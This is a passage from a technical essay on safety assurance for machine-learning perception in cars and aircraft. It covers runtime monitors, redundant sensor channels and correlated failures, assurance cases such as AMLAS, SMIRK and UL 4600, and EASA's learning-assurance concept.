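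In MLEAP's assessment, statistical tests suit the widest range of properties, including bias and variance, while formal methods are the suitable choice for reachability. Trials of the finished system are the most practical but provide less confidence in the network's properties. Galibert and colleagues recommend combining the methods. In May 2024, most formal verification tools were still academic, and a few industrial products were beginning to appear. Better solvers can extend proofs to larger networks, but a pedestrian detector would still lack a requirement to prove.

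## Monitors, redundancy and guards around the learned component

Engineers add safeguards around a pedestrian detector because neither testing nor proof can show that it almost never fails. A runtime monitor checks the detector during operation and triggers a safe response, such as braking, when it finds a problem. A good enough safeguard can make the car far more reliable than its detector.

This argument depends on three premises. The safeguard has to detect errors in time, a safe response has to exist, and the safeguard must not fail on the same inputs as the detector. Suppose the detector fails dangerously with probability p per demand, the monitor catches a share d of these failures early enough, and the response prevents harm in a share s of the failures caught. The remaining probability of harm per demand is then

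p(1 − ds).

If p is 10⁻³ and d and s are both 95 per cent, the result is about 10⁻⁴, a tenfold improvement. Reaching 10⁻⁶ would require d and s to each be about 99.95 per cent. Both shares refer only to demands on which the detector fails, so testing the monitor on ordinary images does little to help estimate them.

False alarms add their own risk. If a car makes one needless emergency stop an hour, and one such stop in 100,000 injures someone, the safeguard causes 10⁻⁵ injuries per hour. This rate is at the upper limit of the range for the lowest integrity level in IEC 61508.

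### Physical limits and a simple controller that takes over

Conventional monitors compare measured quantities with fixed limits. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, gives the example of a factory robot that must not hit anyone. A laser measures the distance to the nearest object, and the robot stops if this is shorter than its braking distance. For a shuttle that travels at 20 km/h and brakes at 3 m/s² after a delay of 0.3 seconds, the limit would be 6.8 metres. Engineers can specify and test this rule by conventional means.

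The rule does not require identifying the object, but it also stops the vehicle for things that don't matter. At 100 km/h, even a car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 57 metres to stop, and on a bend there will often be a sign or a barrier straight ahead within that distance. Ferreira and colleagues consider it too conservative to stop a car for every object its sensors detect.

A simplex architecture combines such a check with a second controller. A capable but unverified controller normally drives the vehicle. The monitor calculates whether a simple, verified controller could still bring the vehicle to safety from its current state, and hands over control before this becomes impossible. For the shuttle, the simple controller might only brake, and the monitor would have to hand over control before the gap ahead shrank to 6.8 metres. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 also covers architectures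 with a supervising channel.

Ferreira et al. and Cima et al. both describe an experimental taxiing system of this type, in which a neural network finds the centre line. The monitor can stop the aircraft if satellite and inertial navigation show that it is too far off course, or if a conventional image-processing program disagrees strongly with the network. In the experiments, the monitor prevented every runway departure that the network would have caused. Taxiing suits this design unusually well, because the aircraft can generally stop safely and navigation equipment measures its position without a camera.

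The same idea works less well when the check takes its measurements from the perception component. *EvoEye* (2026) reports tests of a monitor that warns when the time to collision is too short. With a target of false alarms in at most 1 per cent of safe cases, it caught none of the unsafe cases in one driving scenario and 1.6 per cent in another. Errors in the perceived positions and predicted paths of other vehicles may have contributed to the missed cases.

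### Uncertainty and unfamiliar inputs

Other monitors check for signs that the network is likely to be wrong. The simplest uses the network's own scores. For example, the car might slow down if the network's highest score for an object is below 60 per cent.

Cima and colleagues explain that this works only if the scores are calibrated. About 70 per cent of the answers with a score of 70 per cent should be right, but modern networks often give scores that are too high. Developers can rescale the scores using separate data. According to the National Academies, this takes comparatively little data, but the data must resemble what the system will encounter in use. Rescaling cannot help when the network misses a pedestrian, because there may be no detection to score.

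Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, distinguish three types of monitor, which they apply to a camera system that finds the runway during landing:

- An operational design domain monitor checks whether conditions are those the designers intended, such as daylight.
- An out-of-distribution monitor rejects images unlike the training data, for instance of a runway with an unusual pattern of snow.
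- An out-of-model-scope monitor tries to predict whether this particular network will get an image wrong, however ordinary the image is.

Some monitors flag images that are unfamiliar to the network, but networks don't always get these wrong, and they also make mistakes on familiar images. Ferreira and colleagues report that most of these monitors raised many false alarms and missed many errors when tested against the network's actual mistakes.

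Recognising an unfamiliar image is also difficult because an image contains too many numbers for most statistical tests. Cima and colleagues therefore propose reducing each image to a few quantities, such as brightness and contrast, or to the compressed form that an autoencoder produces. Abnormal values show that the image is abnormal, but an image with normal values may still be abnormal in some other way. For example, software can brighten a dark photograph to a normal average brightness without restoring detail that the camera never recorded.

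The National Academies describe a further problem with detecting novel objects. A network learns only the features it needs for its training task. If outline and size are enough to tell cars from pedestrians, it may learn little else. A horse-drawn cart with roughly the outline and size of a car could then produce nearly the same internal signals as a car, and a novelty detector that reads these signals would not flag the cart as novel.

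Engineers can test a novelty detector by withholding some known types of object from training. A detector that flags 95 of 100 withheld types has a measured detection rate of 95 per cent, but this rate applies to future novelties only if the withheld types are representative of them, which developers cannot check before deployment. The committee states this limit as a formal finding, which also covers detectors that check whether a system has left its operational domain. Both kinds of detector need training data that vary in all the ways that future novel or out-of-domain inputs will.

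The assumption is easier to support for domain detection, because designers have stated the limits of the domain and can ask independent teams to collect examples outside them. But the domain detector may also rely on learned perception. A car designed for motorways in clear daylight can use satellite navigation to check that it is on a motorway, but it may need a camera and a trained network to recognise fog. If that network fails to detect the fog, the car keeps driving in conditions where there is no evidence that its pedestrian detector is reliable.

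### Measured detection and false-alarm rates

A monitor can catch more errors if its designers accept more false alarms. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) measured this trade-off for a detector that finds road users in laser scans. The monitor summarises signals inside the detector over four successive scans, spanning 1.5 seconds, and estimates the probability that the detector has missed a road user. The test covered a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide in front of the car. In 918 of 6,019 scans, the detector failed to place at least one road user within three metres of its true position.

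| Scans with a miss that the monitor catches | Scans without a miss that it wrongly flags |
|---|---|
| 50% | 23.9% |
| 80% | 50.2% |
| 90% | 64.2% |
| 95% | 75.9% |
| 99% | more than 90% |

When set to catch 95 per cent of the misses, this monitor raises an alarm on nearly four scans out of five. A monitor that raised alarms at random would have to flag 95 per cent of all scans to catch the same share.

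An alarm at this setting therefore provides little information. It raises the probability that a scan contains a miss from 15.3 to only 18.4 per cent. If there is no alarm, the probability falls to 3.6 per cent, so the monitor is better at identifying scans that are probably fine than those with a miss.

The detector's own confidence did worse than chance as a warning. Yatbaz and colleagues ranked the scans by their highest detection score, treating a low score as a sign of trouble. They suggest the ranking failed because scans with a miss tend to contain more objects, so at least one is more likely to get a high score.

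These figures do not measure how often a car would brake needlessly or hit someone. Yatbaz and colleagues present the monitor as a lightweight source of supervision, not as a safeguard that could support a safety claim by itself. Using four scans instead of one reduced the false-alarm rate at the 95 per cent setting from 81.8 to 75.9 per cent.

Designers can suppress brief false alarms by waiting for several warnings in a row, but the monitor then catches fewer dangers. When the tests in *EvoEye* required ten consecutive warnings, the researchers' own monitor detected 34.7 per cent of unsafe scenarios. Waiting also uses up stopping distance, as in the emergency brake example.

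Some misses may leave no trace in the detector's internal signals. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) proposes comparing these signals with those of a foundation model, a large network trained on very broad data, to predict when the detector has missed a person. The foundation model may recognise people the detector missed, but assessors must then also establish the reliability of this second large network.

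Ferreira and colleagues recommend evaluating a monitor within the complete system. They describe measures of how much safety the monitor adds, how much hazard remains, and how much useful operation is lost to unnecessary interventions. A high detection rate on a set of images does not establish any of these, because some of the errors caught would have been harmless.

### What the vehicle can do after an alarm

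Ferreira and colleagues observe that most research on monitors does not address what the system should do after an alarm. Vehicles that depend on cameras usually respond by returning control to a person or braking hard. A driver who needs five seconds to take over at 100 km/h will travel 139 metres before doing so. Braking to a standstill is reasonable for a shuttle on a quiet street, but Cima and colleagues point out that it may not be the safest choice on a motorway or a runway, and an aircraft in flight cannot stop at all. Finding a safe path instead requires the positions of surrounding traffic, which may be unavailable without the perception component that has just failed.

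A milder response can be enough. If a car cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, the National Academies suggest that it slow down and move closer, or turn up its headlights at night, to give the camera a better view. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that a system that cannot tell whether an object is a car or a lorry could report a "vehicle", which may be all the decision logic needs. The system could also switch to a backup sensor.

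Designers can accept more false alarms when the response is milder. Slowing slightly for an unclear object a few times an hour is tolerable, whereas hard braking at the same rate would be dangerous. Designers can therefore set a sensitive threshold for slowing down and a stricter one for an emergency stop. But a mild response prevents less harm when the danger is real and close, so the share s in the formula falls.

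### When both channels fail together

Engineers can also add a second source of information, such as a radar with its own detection software. If the car brakes whenever either channel detects a pedestrian, it fails to brake only when both miss. The probability that both miss may not equal the product of their separate failure probabilities, because a situation that is hard for one channel may also be hard for the other.

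Let a(x) be the probability that channel A fails in situation x, and b(x) the same for channel B. If the channels fail independently within any one situation, then averaging over all situations gives

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails) + Cov(a, b).

The covariance is positive if situations that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B. Researchers derived this formula in the 1980s for separately written versions of the same program.

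Suppose 1 per cent of demands are hard, and each channel fails on 10 per cent of those and on no others. Each channel then has a failure probability of 0.01 × 0.1, or 10⁻³. Both channels fail on a hard demand with probability 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01, so the probability that both fail on a randomly chosen demand is 0.01 × 0.01, or 10⁻⁴. Multiplying the two channels' failure probabilities gives only 10⁻⁶. The difference, 9.9 × 10⁻⁵, is the covariance.

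Channel B fails on 0.1 per cent of all demands, but on 10 per cent of those where channel A has failed. The car relies on B only in those cases, so adding it reduces failures tenfold rather than a thousandfold.

The result could also be better or worse, depending on how the failures overlap:

| How the failures overlap | Probability that both channels fail |
|---|---|
| The channels have different hard demands | 0 |
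| Failures are independent across all demands | 10⁻⁶ |
| The channels share the same hard demands but fail independently on them | 10⁻⁴ |
| The channels fail on exactly the same demands | 10⁻³ |

Each channel on its own fails once in 1,000 demands in every row, so testers have to run the channels together to find out which row applies. In 30,000 demands, they would expect about three joint failures if the probability of joint failure is 10⁻⁴, and would probably see none if it is 10⁻⁶. Butler and Finelli showed that the test becomes impractically long for much lower probabilities.

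Designers try to reduce the overlap by choosing sensors with different weaknesses. Low sun can blind a camera but not a radar, though a parked van may hide a pedestrian from both. Two networks trained on the same photographs may have the same gaps even if their structures differ. Two cameras side by side can reveal some missed detections when their results disagree, but low sun can blind both. Ferreira and colleagues also note that simple sensors can check the geometry of a scene but not its meaning. A radar can confirm that something is in the road, but not that a traffic light is red.

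If either channel can trigger the brake, the car makes nearly all the false stops that each channel would cause alone. Requiring both channels to agree before braking makes false stops rarer, but in the worked example the car then misses a pedestrian on 1.9 × 10⁻³ of demands, almost twice as often as with one channel.

### Guards that need perception of their own

A more basic disagreement is whether to rely on safeguards at all or to concentrate on the learned component. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that conventional assurance requires a nearly complete understanding of how critical components behave, which they consider infeasible for learned ones. They therefore want to trust these components as little as possible and surround them with layers of simpler systems, some of which engineers can assure by conventional means.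 They contrast this with the "trustworthy" approach, which seeks assurance for the learned component itself.

A difficulty with their own approach is that a guard also has to perceive the world. To stop a car from hitting another vehicle, the guard has to locate that vehicle, which is hard to do without learned perception. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that many systems will need both approaches. Where a guard contains a learned component, they suggest limiting the trust placed in it, for example by adding layers of defence, using diverse components and dividing the operating conditions into small, well-defined sets. They do not think engineers can validate the assumption that the guard and the main system fail independently.

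In 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors detected her more than five seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and other object. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency brake during automated driving. A guard would only have needed to detect that something was moving into the car's path, whatever it was.

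In a later position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) urge engineers to pursue the safe use of AI instead of safe AI. They again allow that a guard may contain learned components, but call for checkers that are diverse and "demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor". The worked example shows why this is hard to demonstrate. Testers must measure how often the guard fails on demands where the main system has failed, and they have to wait longer for such demands as the main system improves.

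Cima and colleagues are more sceptical about guards and criticise ASTM F3269-17, a standard for unmanned aircraft that allows a component with little assurance of its own if a trusted monitor can hand control to a trusted recovery function. They object that the recovery function may be the hardest part to design, and that switching between controllers can cause unexpected behaviour. They also argue that if the monitor has to be very complex, engineers could probably build a more reliable system by putting that complexity into the main component.

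The last point is persuasive if the monitor has to do the same job as the main component, but a guard often has an easier one, such as checking whether the path is clear. In the worked example, even a guard with the same failure probability as the main channel reduces failures tenfold, so the case for a complex guard depends largely on the covariance.

Cima and colleagues raise a stronger objection: even a perfect monitor does not make the learned component work. It guarantees only that the system detects each failure, however often failures occur. A shuttle that its monitor correctly stops a hundred times an hour is useless as transport, even though the safeguard works. Someone still has to show that the learned detector is reasonably good.

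### The safety assessment of a visual traffic detector

Cima and colleagues worked through these issues for a Daedalean system that detects other aircraft. A camera takes 12-megapixel images, and conventional software cuts them into tiles. A neural network marks any aircraft it finds in each tile, and a conventional tracking program links the detections over time. The system supplements existing collision-avoidance equipment, which relies on other aircraft carrying compatible devices. It is meant for daylight and good visibility, at least 300 feet above the ground. The daylight and height limits can be checked with a clock and a height measurement, without any learned component.

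The study considers two uses of the system, advising a pilot and providing input to a fully autonomous flight computer. The ratings depend on whether the system reports its own failure and whether another aircraft is on a collision course (a "threat" in the table).

| Failure | Pilot advisory | Full autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of detection, reported, no threat | Minor | Minor |
| Loss of detection, reported, threat | Minor | Hazardous |
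| Loss of detection, unreported, no threat | Major | Hazardous |
| Loss of detection, unreported, threat | Hazardous | Catastrophic |
| Wrong information, reported | Minor | Hazardous |
| Wrong information, unreported | Major or hazardous | Catastrophic |

Reporting a failure lowers its severity rating in every case. For an autonomous aircraft with a threat nearby, the rating drops from catastrophic to hazardous, which relaxes the target from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁷ per flight hour on the scale for large aeroplanes. Nobody has shown that a camera-based detector comes close to even the relaxed target, and the monitor must be reliable enough to keep unreported failures within 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

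The milder ratings for the advisory system depend on pilots watching for traffic as carefully as they would without it. If they come to rely on the display, an unreported failure becomes more dangerous than its rating in the table indicates. However, the assessment is cautious in leaving out any help from air traffic control.

Some missed aircraft would be very hard for a monitor to catch. In one of the study's images, a helicopter occupies a single pixel, so the image's overall brightness and contrast would look normal. Making the network more sensitive would increase false detections, which can also be catastrophic, because an autonomous aircraft could pitch down close to the ground in response to one. In one test, a network mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter, possibly because the helicopters in its training images had a similar triangular part below the rotor.

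Cima and colleagues conclude that the network, the tracker and the out-of-distribution monitor should together have a high assurance level, and that adding an external guard should not lower it. The study's public version omits the fault trees and the assurance levels assigned to each part. Readers can therefore see how severe each failure would be, but not how the developers would show that it is rare enough. The study leaves to later work the question of whether a future applicant could claim credit for an external guard.

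## Assurance cases and keeping them valid after deployment

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It should include the reasoning that the public version of the traffic-detector study leaves out.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), writing for the British safety consultancy Adelard, build an assurance case from claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement about the system, such as "the car stops within 16 metres from 50 km/h". Evidence is factual material, such as brake test records, and an argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. An assumption is a claim made without justification.

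### A short case for the emergency brake

Suppose a manufacturer wants to claim that its cars' collisions with pedestrians are acceptably rare. Nobody can test "acceptably rare", so the engineers replace it with a maximum collision rate and state the conditions: daylight, dry roads, speeds up to 50 km/h, and pedestrians who step out at least 25 metres ahead. They then divide the claim into smaller ones until they have direct evidence for each one.

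| Part of the case | Statement | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The car hits such a pedestrian less than once in 10 million hours | Claims A, B and C |
| Claim A | Such a pedestrian appears at most once in 1,000 hours | Recordings of ordinary driving |
| Claim B | If the detector reports the pedestrian within 0.6 seconds, the car stops in time | Brake tests on a track |
| Claim C | The detector takes longer than 0.6 seconds in at most one encounter in 10,000 | Dataset test: it found 97% of pedestrians in single images |
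| Assumption | Owners keep tyres and brakes as good as those on the test car | None |

The arithmetic at the top is correct, since 10⁻³ encounters per hour times 10⁻⁴ failures per encounter is 10⁻⁷ collisions per hour. Supporting claims A and B takes work, but existing methods are enough.

The step from the dataset test to claim C is the weakest, because the test counts images and the claim is about encounters. Since the detector can miss many images in a row, the test shows at best that it is late in no more than 3 per cent of encounters, which is 300 times the rate that claim C allows. To support claim C by testing, the engineers would need about 30,000 encounters without a late detection.

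In a diagram of the case, this step is a line between two boxes and looks as well supported as the other steps. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want each step to have a side claim stating why it is justified. Here the side claim would have to be that the miss rate in single images shows how long misses last, which the shuttle example has already refuted. Bloomfield and colleagues often omit side claims from their own diagrams to save space, but they say a real case would need them.

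### The Adelard templates

Adelard wrote its templates for the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the research laboratory of the UK Ministry of Defence. The templates are meant for surveillance drones and for vehicles that carry equipment over roads and grass.

The top-level claim that the system is acceptably safe depends on three others: that the requirements cover everything needed for safety, that the system meets them when it enters service, and that it will continue to meet them. Learned components make all three harder to support. Engineers may be unable to express a requirement in testable form, test results may give too little confidence, and frequent updates leave reviewers little time to reassess the system.

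Separate templates cover the requirements, the hazard analysis, a monitor architecture, a learned sensor and changes over time. Engineers have to argue that the requirements are well defined, complete and valid. For the learned sensor, they combine real and simulated trials with evidence about how developers collected the data and trained the model. They also have to claim that each piece of evidence is trustworthy. Bloomfield and colleagues admit that this could become "horribly recursive", because evidence of trustworthiness has to be trustworthy too.

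The templates do not fully cover the role of human operators or the computing platforms that run the networks. Both gaps matter for the brake because a driver may rely on it and the car's processor may run the network at lower precision.

### AMLAS stage by stage

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a University of York method, covers only the learned component, but in more detail. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) explain the method's six stages using a stop-sign detector as an example. Developers complete part of the argument at each stage, so they write the assurance case while they build the component.

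In the scoping stage, developers decide how many stop signs the vehicle may miss per 1,000 miles, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver, and work out from that what the detector must achieve. In the stop-sign example, it has to find a sign in 95 per cent of images taken within 80 metres, place it within 1.2 metres of its true position, and report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1 per cent of images. At thirty images a second, the last limit still allows a false stop sign about every three seconds, so the decision logic must ignore brief detections.

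In the requirements stage, the developers translate these needs into measures that suit a network. The example requires a mean average precision of at least 0.90, a score that combines missed signs, false signs and errors in position. The network must maintain this score across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. The combined score can be high despite a poor result on one requirement, so the developers must also show that 0.90 is enough to satisfy all three.

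The data stage requires data that are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. The ranges in the example give 1,728 combinations of conditions, and the developers need images of every combination that can occur. Their images come from Germany and the car will drive in Britain, so they remove signs that British roads do not have. They also find too few images with heavy rain, so they add synthetic ones. They keep separate data sets for development, testing candidate networks, and final verification.

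During the learning stage, the developers log each design decision and the reason for it. If several networks meet the requirements, the developers might have to choose between one that misses fewer signs and one that reports fewer false ones. Independent testers verify the network using deliberately difficult images, such as a half-hidden sign in fog and poor light. They can also add fog until the network fails. If the vehicle will never encounter fog that thick, they can argue that the network is robust.

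In the deployment stage, the developers repeat the tests on the vehicle's own hardware. They record their assumptions about the hardware and the surroundings, and plan how to detect when an assumption no longer holds.

Researchers have applied AMLAS to a wildfire alert system, a tool that recommends drug and fluid doses for sepsis, and a tool that helps diagnose prostate cancer. AMLAS has also informed guidance for UK defence, the English health service and road vehicles (ISO/PAS 8800). The method mainly addresses networks that learn from labelled examples before deployment, and *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it to systems that learn by trial and error. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) criticises AMLAS for concentrating on development and having little software support.

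Experts also disagree about how much a careful development process proves about a network. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, by Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, reports on an April 2024 meeting of engineers and researchers from industry, universities and public bodies at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. It records the view of some experts that engineers will for now have to establish the integrity of learned systems by experiment rather than by rigour in training and testing. Unlike the process for aircraft software, AMLAS does not yet have a long safety record, so the documents it produces are better evidence that developers were careful than that the network is reliable.

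### A complete case for a simulated brake

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applies the whole of AMLAS to SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency brake that exists only in a driving simulator. Radar finds an object in the car's path, and a network decides from the camera image whether it is a pedestrian. A monitor then rejects images unlike the training data, so the car does not brake for a traffic cone. Even for this narrow task on simulated country roads, the assurance case consists of 34 documents, data sets and other items.

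The researchers published all of it, so outsiders can check their reasoning. These are results from the verification data, which played no part in training:

| Result | Network alone | Network with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| False detections within 80 m | 330 | 23 |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | 165 | 2,927 |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | 0.13% | 2.3% |
| Missed men, all distances | 54 | 2,600 |
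| Missed women, all distances | 74 | 87 |

SMIRK needs the monitor to meet its limit for false detections, but the monitor also makes it miss nearly eighteen times as many pedestrians at close range. Some trade-off of this kind is defensible, because a driver can still brake for a missed pedestrian but can do nothing about a sudden false stop.

Men account for 92 per cent of the extra misses, and SMIRK with its monitor misses men about thirty times as often as women. The simulator draws people from a small catalogue of figures, so a single outfit may be the cause. The project's log of erroneous behaviour lists hidden pedestrians, distant children and the monitor's weakness at short range, but not the difference between men and women.

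The case also contains an inconsistency, even though a team had formally inspected the requirements and the case went through peer review. Under the written requirement, SMIRK may miss a pedestrian at most once in five successive images, in 99 per cent of sequences, but the results table accepts two or more misses in up to 3 per cent of sequences. SMIRK missed two or more in 2.3 per cent of sequences, which passes the limit in the table but fails the written requirement. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements.

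SMIRK's top safety requirement is to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. In 25 scenarios with pedestrians, it braked every time but still hit the pedestrian twice, once at almost full speed. Both runs met the requirement as worded. If the top claim had been about collisions, as in the short case above, the two collisions would have needed an explanation.

Borg and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their simulated data. Almost nothing in their scenes varies except the clouds, and only scripted objects appear. About 97 per cent of the verification images contain a pedestrian, and the rest show simple shapes. The low rate of false detections is therefore weak evidence that the rate would be low on a real road, where there are dogs, posters and bin bags.

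### UL 4600 and completeness without a pass mark

In April 2020, the American safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories (UL) published UL 4600, a standard for the safety case of a whole automated vehicle. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* explains that the 281-page document deals with the quality of the safety argument and does not prescribe technology or tests.

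Assessors check whether the case is reasonably complete and well formed. UL's standard requires some specific items, such as a hazard log, but accepts any reasonable way of compiling it. The standard also contains long lists of topics to consider when writing a case, which The Robot Report describes as ranging from the supply chain to maintenance and disposal. According to the scope text on GlobalSpec, these lists are not exhaustive, and meeting the requirements may not be enough for an acceptable case.

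UL's *Intent and key principles* states that UL 4600 has no pass/fail criteria for safety and sets no acceptable level of risk. If one manufacturer argues for one collision in 10 million hours and another for one in 100,000, an assessor can examine how well each has justified its figure, but nothing in UL 4600 rules out either. Manufacturers have to take such limits from elsewhere. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* describes UL 4600 as an umbrella for other standards, such as ISO 26262, and *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* pairs it with ISO 5083, which includes risk criteria and validation metrics.

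Lists of topics are a good way to find a missing topic, such as pedestrians in wheelchairs. They are less useful for finding faulty reasoning about a topic that is present, such as the step from images to encounters in the brake case. An assessor needs to understand detectors to find that fault.

### Whether writing a case finds faults

Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases, and twelve gave compliance with a standard, regulation or contract as a motive. People who write a case to show that a system is safe tend to favour evidence that supports that conclusion, and this bias has contributed to severe accidents.

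A common remedy is to record defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false or its support inadequate. Those writing the assurance case must then resolve each one with further argument or evidence, or explain why they accept the remaining doubt. For claim C, a defeater might be "unless low sun hides the pedestrian for a whole second".

One interviewee's team had written a safety case for every release of its product. When the team first searched systematically for defeaters (reasons to doubt a safety case), it found about 25 problems it had not seen before, about a dozen of which it could not easily fix. This is decent evidence for searching for defeaters, but also evidence against safety cases written without such a search, since the team's earlier ones had missed all of these problems. But this is one person's account, from a sample that the researchers recruited through their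 own contacts, and nobody knows whether a good test programme would have found the same problems. Published safety arguments are scarce too. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) searched two decades of papers and ended up with only six, even with its researchers' own work included.

Nobody has a clear rule for when to stop looking for defeaters, and a team can turn an ordinary claim into one by rewording it. One proposed measure of confidence is the fraction of defeaters that have been resolved, so a team could improve its score by adding doubts that are easy to dismiss.

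In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) warn that poor records let companies game audits in this way. They used 46 papers to derive sixteen things to document about each doubt, including who raised it and with what expertise, how the team resolved it, what risk remains, and what should cause the team to reopen it. Companies may resist recording who raised a doubt. In the SMIRK project, the industrial partners were so worried about liability that the researchers largely removed the record of who had contributed what.

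Independent assessors also help guard against wishful arguments. All 19 interviewees used some form of review, though one thought people relied on it too much. An outsider has less reason to agree with the argument's writers but also knows less about the system. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes reviewers having to find the argument in hundreds of pages whose writers assumed readers shared their knowledge.

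### Adding up confidence

Even if every step in an assurance case is plausible, readers still have to judge the whole. Suppose the top claim requires ten sub-claims to be true, and an assessor is 95 per cent confident in each. Confidence in the top claim then depends on how the doubts are related. It is about 60 per cent (0.95¹⁰) if the doubts are independent, 95 per cent if the sub-claims are either all true or all false, and 50 per cent if no two of them can be false at once.

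Researchers have proposed several ways to calculate confidence across a whole assurance case. One requires two numbers for nearly every box in the diagram, or about 1,000 for an industrial case with 500 boxes. Thirteen of the 19 interviewees had a negative opinion of such methods, and only two had used one on a real system. Diemert and colleagues also report that Graydon and Holloway had earlier tried to reproduce published examples, but had little success or obtained implausible results.

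The practitioners at Dagstuhl disagreed about what an assurance case is for. Some want a model that a computer can evaluate and update as new data arrive. Others see the case as a way for people to explain risk to each other, and would keep calculations separate and cite them as evidence. The second view fits the brake case better. Tests can contradict a claimed failure rate for the detector, but a confidence of 86 per cent in the entire argument is hard to check. Engineers can therefore use the conservative methods described earlier to quantify individual claims without calculating an overall confidence.

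Templates can also encourage people to fill in boxes without thinking. Bloomfield and colleagues intend their templates as scaffolding that supports the user's own work, unlike a standard form for a will, where a lawyer has already done the thinking. This intention is reasonable, but it does not prevent careless use. Borg and colleagues took SMIRK's 93 per cent accuracy requirement from an example in the AMLAS guidance and then validated it empirically, but a less careful team could have copied it without checking.

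### Indicators, incidents and retraining

An assurance case describes a particular system in a particular environment, and both change after deployment. UL 4600 therefore covers safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether a claim in the case still holds.

The brake case shows why engineers should attach indicators to the smaller claims as well as the top one. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving an hour a day, covers 365,000 hours a year. If the top claim is barely true, the fleet will have one collision every 27 years on average. If the real rate is ten times as high, the first collision will still take 2.7 years on average. But claim A implies no more than about one encounter a day. If the cars record ten a day, the engineers will know within a week that the claim is wrong. For claim C, they can count how often the radar follows a moving object for more than 0.6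 seconds before the camera recognises a pedestrian. Many of these late detections will be harmless because the pedestrian is far away.

Troubitsyna and colleagues report a proposal to treat the claims of a strong safety case as prior beliefs and update them with such data. The difficulties include accounting for indicators that depend on each other and combining confidence across the case. The participants also disagreed about whether a company may responsibly remove the safety driver while it is still gathering evidence. Some thought that a company could not sell a driverless car without showing that it works without a driver, while others saw such tests as marketing. The participants also expected problems with the statistics, because after a crash a manufacturer may argue that the event was too rare to count or that the next software version has fixed the cause.

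Incidents can show that the hazard analysis is incomplete. Early use of the prostate cancer tool by doctors revealed that it could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the tissue on its map. The developers had not listed this hazard and had to return to the first stage of AMLAS. Indicators tied to the original claims might not have revealed the problem, because none of those claims was about the map.

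Retraining the network leaves claims A and B of the brake case intact, since it changes neither pedestrians nor brakes, but claim C loses its direct evidence. The developers must then repeat the tests or justify reusing the old results, which raises the statistical difficulties described earlier. Adelard's template for change requires separate arguments that the change itself is adequate, that developers have implemented it correctly, and that the infrastructure for delivering it works. Troubitsyna and colleagues want tools that show which claims a change affects, because manual review is too slow for frequent releases.

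### The outer loop for novelties

The National Academies conclude that many safety-critical systems with learned components work in an open world, where they will encounter things that did not exist during development or that nobody anticipated. The Academies call for an "outer loop" around the system's ordinary operation. When the system detects something new, such as an unfamiliar kind of vehicle, engineers identify it, collect images of it for training and for verification, and retrain the network. They may also have to change the control software, because a new kind of vehicle may turn or brake differently.

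The loop corrects the system only after the novelty has appeared on the road, and collecting data, retraining and testing take time. Until the new version is ready, the operator has to keep the cars away from places where the novelty occurs, or make them slow down and keep their distance. Otherwise the cars will be driving in conditions that the assurance case does not cover.

The loop also depends on a novelty detector, which gets its first real test in operation. That test is incomplete because the cars will not report a novelty that looks familiar to the network, like the horse-drawn cart described earlier. Engineers can look for such cases in other records, such as disagreements between radar and camera or occasions when a driver braked and the car did not. If a novelty does not appear in those records either, it enters the loop only after an accident.

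## Certification in aviation and the concept of learning assurance

A regulator must certify a new type of aircraft before an airline can carry passengers on it, so lessons from an outer loop in service arrive too late for the first approval. Regulators and the joint SAE and EUROCAE committee have been trying to give manufacturers a recognised way to show that a learned component complies with the rules, which they did not have in 2021.

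The most detailed guidance is Issue 02 of EASA's Concept Paper, published in March 2024, which sets out in 283 pages what the agency expects of applicants. Its central idea is learning assurance, the planned activities by which developers show, with adequate confidence, that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process. They must also show that the component meets its requirements at a stated level of performance, and that it generalises well and is robust enough. EASA calls its objectives a first usable set, not definitive guidance, and admits that current technology may not be good enough to meet some of them.

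### The W-shaped process

In the conventional V-model, engineers developing a camera system that shows pilots where the runway is during an approach would design it on the left arm of the V, write its code at the bottom and test it on the right arm. If the system uses a neural network, EASA replaces the bottom with two smaller valleys, one for training the network and one for installing it in the aircraft, which turns the V into a W. Engineers still write requirements for the system at the top of the left arm and check the finished system against them at the top of the right.

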